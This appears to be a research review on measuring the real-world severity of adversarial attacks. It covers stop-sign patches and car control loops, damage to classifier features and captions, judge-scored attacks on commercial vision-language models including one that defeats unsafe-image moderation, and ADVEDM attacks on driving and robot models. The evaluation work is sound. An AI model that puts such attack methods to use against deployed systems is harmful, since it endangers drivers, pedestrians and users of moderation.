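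Xin and colleagues also trained networks to enlarge this radius. On CIFAR-10, with both σ and the L2 limit at 0.5, they certified 92.4 per cent of images in the sensitive class against one chosen mistake, compared with 58.0 per cent for the best method trained for overall robustness. When every mistake on one sensitive class counted, the figures were 54.8 and 27.3 per cent. But an existing method that gave the sensitive images more weight reached 53.5 per cent, so most of that second gain came from using the costs at all.

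In a direct comparison at a limit of 0.25, the method's certified robustness for one pair of classes was similar to that of Zhang and Evans's method (93.5 against 92.4 per cent), but its clean accuracy was far higher (80.9 against 61.2 per cent).

They also tested the method on HAM10k, a set of skin-lesion photographs, with a cost of 10 for calling a malignant lesion benign and 1 for the reverse. Certified cost-sensitive robustness was 34.4 per cent, compared with 21.7 per cent for the best competing method, and the robust cost was 1.17, compared with 1.41. These are real improvements, but the network recognised only 41.3 per cent of the malignant lesions even without an attack, and a clinic would have to fix that before addressing adversarial attacks.

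### What the whole system does with a mistake

A cost matrix assigns harm to a label, but harm comes from what a system does with the label. Each entry is really an average over outcomes:

cost(j, k) = Σ_o P(outcome o | j read as k) · harm(o)

For a car, the probabilities depend on its speed, its brakes and how long the mistake lasts. A misreading in one video frame may have no effect.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested this with patches that hide a stop sign from an object detector, a mistake that would need an extra "no object" column in a cost matrix. They printed attacked signs, filmed them at distances from 4 to 45 metres, and measured how often four detectors found them. They fed these detection rates into a driving simulator with object tracking, planning and control.

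The most successful patch hid the sign in 71.2 per cent of cases, averaged over distance. Yet none of the published attacks made the simulated car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour, because the car's tracker always registered the sign before the car had to start braking. At 30 miles per hour, the car has to start braking about 15 metres from the sign, and the detector still found one of the attacked signs in 90.4 per cent of frames between 15 and 20 metres.

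The 71.2 per cent figure is also misleading in itself, because the test counted every missed sign as a success for the attack, even beyond 20 metres, where the detector could not detect a clean sign either. Counted the same way, a sign with no patch would score about 66 per cent.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the patches for the distances that affect braking. The best patch's average success rate rose from 71.2 to 87.8 per cent, and the share of tests in which the car ran the sign at 25 miles per hour rose from 0 to 100 per cent. The consequences for the whole system can therefore worsen sharply even when the attack's success rate rises only moderately.

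Whether an attack causes a collision also depends on the vehicle's speed. In simulation, a published T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians from the YOLO v3 detector led to collisions in none of the runs at 25 miles per hour, half at 30 and 80 per cent at 35. Each figure comes from only ten runs, so the percentages are rough. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the stop-sign result as a reason to test attacks on real hardware with the full control loop running.

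Tests on commercial cars show a similar gap. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a later study with the same lead author, tested published sign-hiding attacks on four car models. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers. But some attacks worked every time against particular functions, so the low average understates the risk to the affected cars.

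The study traces part of the gap to memory. Many commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it, so an attack that hides a sign must succeed every time the system could detect it, while an attack that makes a false sign appear needs to succeed only once. If a system had 20 independent chances to detect a sign, an attack with a 90 per cent chance of hiding it each time would succeed overall in 12 per cent of cases, and an attack with a 10 per cent chance of making a false sign appear each time would succeed in 88 per cent.

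## Damage to internal features and generated descriptions

Other software often uses the internal features that a classifier computes before its label. A captioning program, for example, may take these features from an ImageNet classifier and ignore its class scores. Ganeshan and colleagues therefore asked whether the features of an attacked image still hold usable information about the original picture. If they do, an attack with a 100% fooling rate may do only limited damage to the caption.

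The last layer scores class i as W_i · h plus a constant, where h is the vector of final features. To flip the label from class 0 to class k, an attack only has to change h along the direction W_k − W_0 until k's score is higher. In ResNet-152, h contains 2,048 numbers, but the probabilities of the 1,000 classes depend on only 999 differences between scores. At least 1,049 independent directions in feature space therefore have no effect on the classifier's output. Any severity measure based on labels or ranks would be the same whether an attack preserved or destroyed the information in those directions.

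### Turning features back into images

Feature inversion is a way to see what a set of features contains. Given the features ψ(x) of an image x, it searches for an image x′ that has nearly the same features, by minimising

‖ψ(x′) − ψ(x)‖² + R(x′)

where R penalises images that look unnatural. Ganeshan and colleagues inverted the features of clean and attacked photographs at several layers of VGG-16 and at a late layer of Inception-V3, another ImageNet classifier. The images recovered after PGD closely resembled those recovered from the clean photographs, even though the label had changed. After FDA, their own attack, the later layers gave images with little trace of the original subject.

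These are a few selected pictures, and they need careful interpretation. The attacked image looks like the original to a person and has exactly the features that the search is trying to match, so a perfect inversion could return a normal-looking photograph for either attack. The pictures differ between the attacks because of what the search finds in practice, which depends on the penalty R as well as the features.

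### How far the features move

Cosine distance measures the same effect. It is one minus the cosine similarity between the feature vectors of the clean and attacked images. It is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles, which is the maximum here because the final features of these networks are never negative. Ganeshan and colleagues averaged the distance over 1,000 images, using ten attack steps and a perturbation limit of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. They also computed a rank distance, which is the average shift in position when the features are sorted by size. It is less sensitive to a few extreme values.

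| Attack | ResNet-152, cosine | ResNet-152, rank | Inception-V3, cosine | Inception-V3, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with the CW objective | 0.37 | 13.56 | 0.41 | 14.97 |
| Plain PGD | 0.49 | 15.00 | 0.51 | 16.11 |
| Least-likely PGD | 0.60 | 16.29 | 0.49 | 17.38 |
| FDA | 0.81 | 19.17 | 0.55 | 19.01 |

On ResNet-152, a cosine distance of 0.49 corresponds to an angle of about 59 degrees, and 0.81 to about 79 degrees. PGD moves the final features a long way too, and the distances alone give little reason to think that much of the original survives. The comparison doesn't include a baseline that would help interpret these distances, such as the typical distance between two clean photographs of different subjects. On Inception-V3, least-likely PGD does less damage than plain PGD by cosine distance but more by rank distance.

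FDA's lead is partly built in. At each position in each layer, it takes the average activation on the clean image and treats the activations above that average as support for the current prediction. It then searches for a perturbation that maximises

Σ_layers [ log ‖activations that were below average‖ − log ‖activations that were above average‖ ]

This weakens the strong activations and strengthens the weak ones throughout the network, without using a class label. PGD uses the same perturbation budget to change the class scores, so a measure of feature change will favour the attack designed to change features.

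The meaning of a feature distance also depends on which network's features it compares. A large distance can indicate damage in the network under attack, while a small distance in another network can be taken as a sign that people won't notice the change. In *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2022) built an attack that pushes an image's features away from their original position and towards those of the most dissimilar image in the same batch. They then measured visibility with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares clean and attacked images in the feature space of Inception-V3, and counted a low score as a success. On ImageNet their attack scored 3.90, against 11.56 for an earlier attack designed to be hard to see.

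### What a caption keeps

Testing the features on a task other than classification gives more independent evidence of damage. Ganeshan and colleagues chose Show-and-Tell, a program that writes captions for photographs. Its designers took an Inception-V3 network trained on ImageNet and trained it for two million more steps on captioning. The attacks used only the original ImageNet classifier, without access to the captioning program or the network's later weights.

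The test compares the program's captions with captions written by people. CIDEr measures the overlap in short word sequences and gives more weight to sequences that are rare across the dataset. SPICE extracts the objects, attributes and relations in each caption and measures how many match. BLEU-1 counts shared single words. The last column gives the scores when the program receives pure noise instead of a photograph.

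| Metric | No attack | Plain PGD | FDA | Pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 103.21 | 47.95 | 4.90 | 2.84 |
| SPICE | 18.07 | 9.60 | 2.04 | 1.00 |
| BLEU-1 | 71.61 | 57.04 | 39.80 | 37.60 |

A caption can score points for common words alone, so the noise column serves as a baseline. Captions of noise still score 37.60 on BLEU-1, which makes FDA's 39.80 a near-total failure even though it is less than a 50 per cent drop from the clean score. A fairer measure is the share of the gap between the clean and noise scores that an attack removes. Plain PGD removes 55 per cent of the gap by CIDEr, 50 per cent by SPICE and 43 per cent by BLEU-1, while FDA removes between 93 and 98 per cent. Adjusting for noise in this way removes most of the difference between metrics, although Ganeshan and colleagues say that content metrics such as SPICE fall much further than the others.

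PGD and FDA have nearly the same fooling rate on Inception-V3, since each changed the predicted label of more than 99 per cent of images even at half this perturbation limit. Captions score about half as well after PGD as they did before it, and after FDA they are almost as bad as captions of noise. The fooling rate doesn't measure this difference because a label names one subject, while a caption also describes the setting, the other objects and what they are doing. The caption scores are averages, so PGD may have made every caption about half right, or ruined half of them and left the rest intact.

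The result also suggests that cosine distance is a poor measure of this kind of damage. On Inception-V3 the distances for plain PGD and FDA are 0.51 and 0.55, yet their CIDEr scores differ by a factor of ten. Cosine distance treats all directions in feature space alike, but the captioning program evidently relies on some much more than others. The extra training may also have changed the features enough to weaken PGD's perturbations more than FDA's.

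A second test, which gave the attacks full access to the captioning program, partly settles this. PGD did more damage than in the first test, cutting CIDEr from 94.90 to 31.70, but FDA cut it further, to 4.14. An attack that other researchers designed specifically for captioning cut it to 10.80. These figures don't show that FDA is the stronger method in general, because the captioning attack did slightly better on BLEU-1 and its main purpose is to force a chosen caption.

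Ganeshan and colleagues found the same pattern in style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the style of a painting. PGD images kept enough structure to give a normal result, but FDA images gave a badly damaged one. They showed example pictures but reported no scores. All the networks date from 2019 or earlier.

### When the answer is a sentence

Vision-language models take an image and a question and reply in text, so they have no list of classes and no top label to change. A model may describe the same photograph as "a dog on a beach" one time and "a beagle running on sand" the next. Counting every change in wording as a successful attack would therefore give a fooling rate near 100 per cent even when there was no attack.

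Researchers usually measure success by meaning instead. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, try to make a model describe a chosen target image when it looks at a perturbed version of another image. The model under attack describes both the perturbed image and the target, and a language model acting as judge rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. With s_i as the rating for pair i and τ as the threshold, the success rate is

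ASR(τ) = (100/N) Σ_i 1[ s_i > τ ]

The paper uses τ = 0.5 for its main results and also reports the average similarity, the mean of all the s_i. As with the WordNet scores, averaging the thresholded measure over every threshold from 0 to 1 gives the graded measure.

On ten commercial models, with a perturbation limit of 16/255, the new attack had a success rate of 77.1 per cent and an average similarity of 0.648. The best earlier attack reached 65.5 per cent and 0.583. Since every failure scores between 0 and 0.5, the new attack's successes must average between 0.69 and 0.84. The judge's instructions reserve scores of 0.7 and above for descriptions of the same subject with the same core meaning, so a typical success is fairly close to the target. The weakest attack averaged 0.025, which suggests that unrelated descriptions score close to zero with this judge, whereas they score well above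 zero on BLEU-1.

Nie and colleagues also varied the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 on 19 models, comparing their attack with the earlier FOA-Attack. Both success rates fell as the threshold rose. The new attack stayed ahead over most of the range, but many of the curves approached zero at the strictest settings, where the gap almost closed. The ranking of these two attacks therefore doesn't depend on choosing 0.5 as the threshold. They didn't test the study's other five attacks this way, and some of those have much closer results. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, two of them had success rates of 76.4 and 76.7 per cent but average similarities of 0.643 and 0.627, so the two measures rank them in opposite orders.

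### Different thresholds, different rates

Other papers use different thresholds. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), which introduced the widely used M-Attack method, counts any score above 0.3 as a success. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports results at both 0.3 and 0.7. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses 0.5 and also checks 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8. Its attack had the highest success rate at every threshold, but at 0.8 that rate was only 19 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for M-Attack and FOA-Attack.

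In the scoring instructions that Nie and colleagues print, a score between 0.3 and 0.5 means that two descriptions share a general theme but are not very similar. A threshold of 0.3 can thus count a loosely related answer as a complete success. Results in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), which also uses 0.3, suggest that this can hide differences between attacks. On GPT-5, M-Attack succeeded on 96 per cent of 100 image pairs and the paper's new attack on 97 per cent. The paper also gave each target image three keywords and checked how many of them the model's description mentioned or implied. M-Attack conveyed more of the target by this measure, matching at least two keywords on 63 per cent of pairs, compared with 39 per cent for the new attack.

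Differences other than the threshold also make papers hard to compare. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* reports a success rate of 9 per cent for M-Attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Nie and colleagues report 42.8 per cent for the same attack, model and perturbation limit, with a stricter threshold. A stricter threshold cannot raise the rate for a fixed set of scores, and sampling error is too small to explain the gap, even with 100 pairs. The image pairs, the networks used to build the perturbations, and the judge are all possible causes.

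### A language model as judge

Every figure of this kind depends on the judge. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* compared its judge with human evaluation on 300 samples and found 93.7 per cent agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

These two figures imply a chance agreement of about 67 per cent, so the judge did much better than guessing. It still disagreed with people on about 19 of the 300 samples. If all those errors were in the same direction, they would shift a success rate by 6.3 points, far more than the one-point difference between the two attacks on GPT-5. The check also tested only the yes-or-no verdict, and a judge that reliably places answers above or below 0.3 may not reliably distinguish 0.6 from 0.7.

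A judge's leniency can change the apparent size of an improvement in success rate. Suppose attack A scores 0.45 on every image and attack B scores 0.55. At a threshold of 0.5, A's success rate is 0 and B's is 100 per cent. A more lenient judge that adds 0.1 to every score would give both attacks 100 per cent. The difference in average similarity is 0.1 under either judge. A threshold can also magnify a modest shift in scores. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026), which uses the language model Qwen-3.8-27B as its judge, reports that a better starting point for one attack raised the average score by 0.093 and the success rate by 15.3 percentage points. Average similarity is therefore the safer measure for comparing attacks, provided the same judge scores them all.

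Nie and colleagues also tell the judge to ignore fine details and not to mark a description down for extra information that doesn't contradict the other description. This is reasonable for testing whether a model describes the target, but it makes a high score a poor measure of how much of the original picture survived. In one of their examples, the source is a motorboat and the target is a group of sheep in a field. Several models described sheep inside a red vehicle, and some mentioned the Yamaha name from the boat.

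The model under attack also writes the description of the target image, so it partly determines the standard the judge uses to score it. A model that writes short, vague descriptions may match more easily than one that lists details, even if both are equally robust. Having people or one fixed model describe all the target images would remove this problem.

### Failed attacks that still do damage

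Measuring similarity to a target can also miss damage. If an attack aims for sheep and the model describes a kitchen, the judge's score is near zero, although the model no longer recognises the boat in the original image. Question answering avoids this because it tests whether the model can still answer questions about what the original image shows. Nie and colleagues asked questions about 300 photographs. Six commercial models had an average accuracy of 60.7 per cent without an attack and 16.1 per cent under the group's own attack.

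M-Attack lowered it to 29.3 per cent, less than half the clean figure. Yet in the description test, on different images and nearly the same six models, M-Attack reached its target only 39.7 per cent of the time. Many of the attacks that missed their target probably still damaged the model's answers. The targeted success rate may therefore understate the harm, whereas the usual worry is that the fooling rate overstates it.

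A test can also measure one specific harmful mistake. Nie and colleagues showed models images with unsafe content, such as violence, and asked whether the images were safe. The attack lowered the average detection rate from 76.3 to 9.1 per cent on GPT-5.5, and from 65.7 to 1.0 per cent on Claude Opus 4.8. This test needs no judge of similarity, because every missed image is an error that a moderation system is meant to prevent.

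### When more damage makes a weaker attack

The feature and caption tests count an attack as stronger when it damages the features or captions more, which is wrong for the attacks in *ADVEDM* (2025). These attacks target vision-language models that control cars and robot arms, and they try to change the model's perception of a single object while leaving the rest of the scene alone. ADVEDM-R removes an object from what the model perceives, and ADVEDM-A adds one.

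The paper measures how much of the scene survives with a semantic preservation rate. A language model lists the objects mentioned in the description of the clean image (D) and in that of the attacked image (D′), and the rate is

SPR = |D′ ∩ D| / |D|

The table compares the two attacks with three earlier ones. In the description test, an attack succeeds if it removes the chosen object from the text or adds it. In the driving test, it succeeds only if the model makes the decision that would be right if the object really were absent or present.

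| Attack | Success, description | Objects preserved | Success, driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on image features | 73.9% | 19.2% | 19.5% |
| MF-it | 83.1% | 14.8% | 17.3% |
| MF-ii | 85.2% | 11.3% | 14.3% |
| ADVEDM-R | 76.8% | 66.7% | 80.8% |
| ADVEDM-A | 70.2% | 71.6% | 76.3% |

When the model only has to describe the scene, the earlier attacks do at least as well as the new ones. An attack that destroys the whole scene also removes the chosen object, so it gets full credit. When the model has to drive, the earlier attacks' success rates fall below 20 per cent. The order of the three earlier attacks also reverses, with the most destructive one last, although they differ by only a few points.

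In the paper's example, the clean image shows a green light and a truck ahead, and the model's output is to continue at a safe distance. With an earlier attack method, the output describes a plate of fruit and a cat, states that they have no connection with driving, and gives no decision. With ADVEDM-R, the output still mentions the green light but not the truck, and states that the car can accelerate. The ADVEDM-R output is far closer to the correct description than the earlier attack's output, and much more likely to cause a crash.

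Stronger perturbations have a similar drawback. As the perturbation limit rose, the ADVEDM attacks succeeded more often, but from 12/255 upwards they preserved far fewer of the other objects. The ADVEDM paper chose 8/255 as the best compromise. Most measures in this field, by contrast, can only improve for the attacker as the limit rises.

The preservation rate also has flaws. As printed, the formula includes the target object in D, so an attack that removes only the target from a scene of three objects would score 66.7 per cent, the same as ADVEDM-R's average. The rate does not account for invented objects or changes in position, so a description that moved a pedestrian from the pavement to the road would score 100 per cent. Two descriptions of the same clean photograph may list different objects, so even an unattacked image could score below 100 per cent.

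The driving test favours ADVEDM, just as feature distance favours FDA, because it scores attacks on the controlled change that ADVEDM aims for. It also counts an attack as failed if it leaves the model without a decision. That is fair if the car can slow down safely or hand over to a driver, but losing the planner in fast traffic may be seriously dangerous. In the robot-arm test, an earlier attack made the model report that it couldn't find the objects and abort the task, which would fully achieve the goal of an attacker who wanted to stop a production line.
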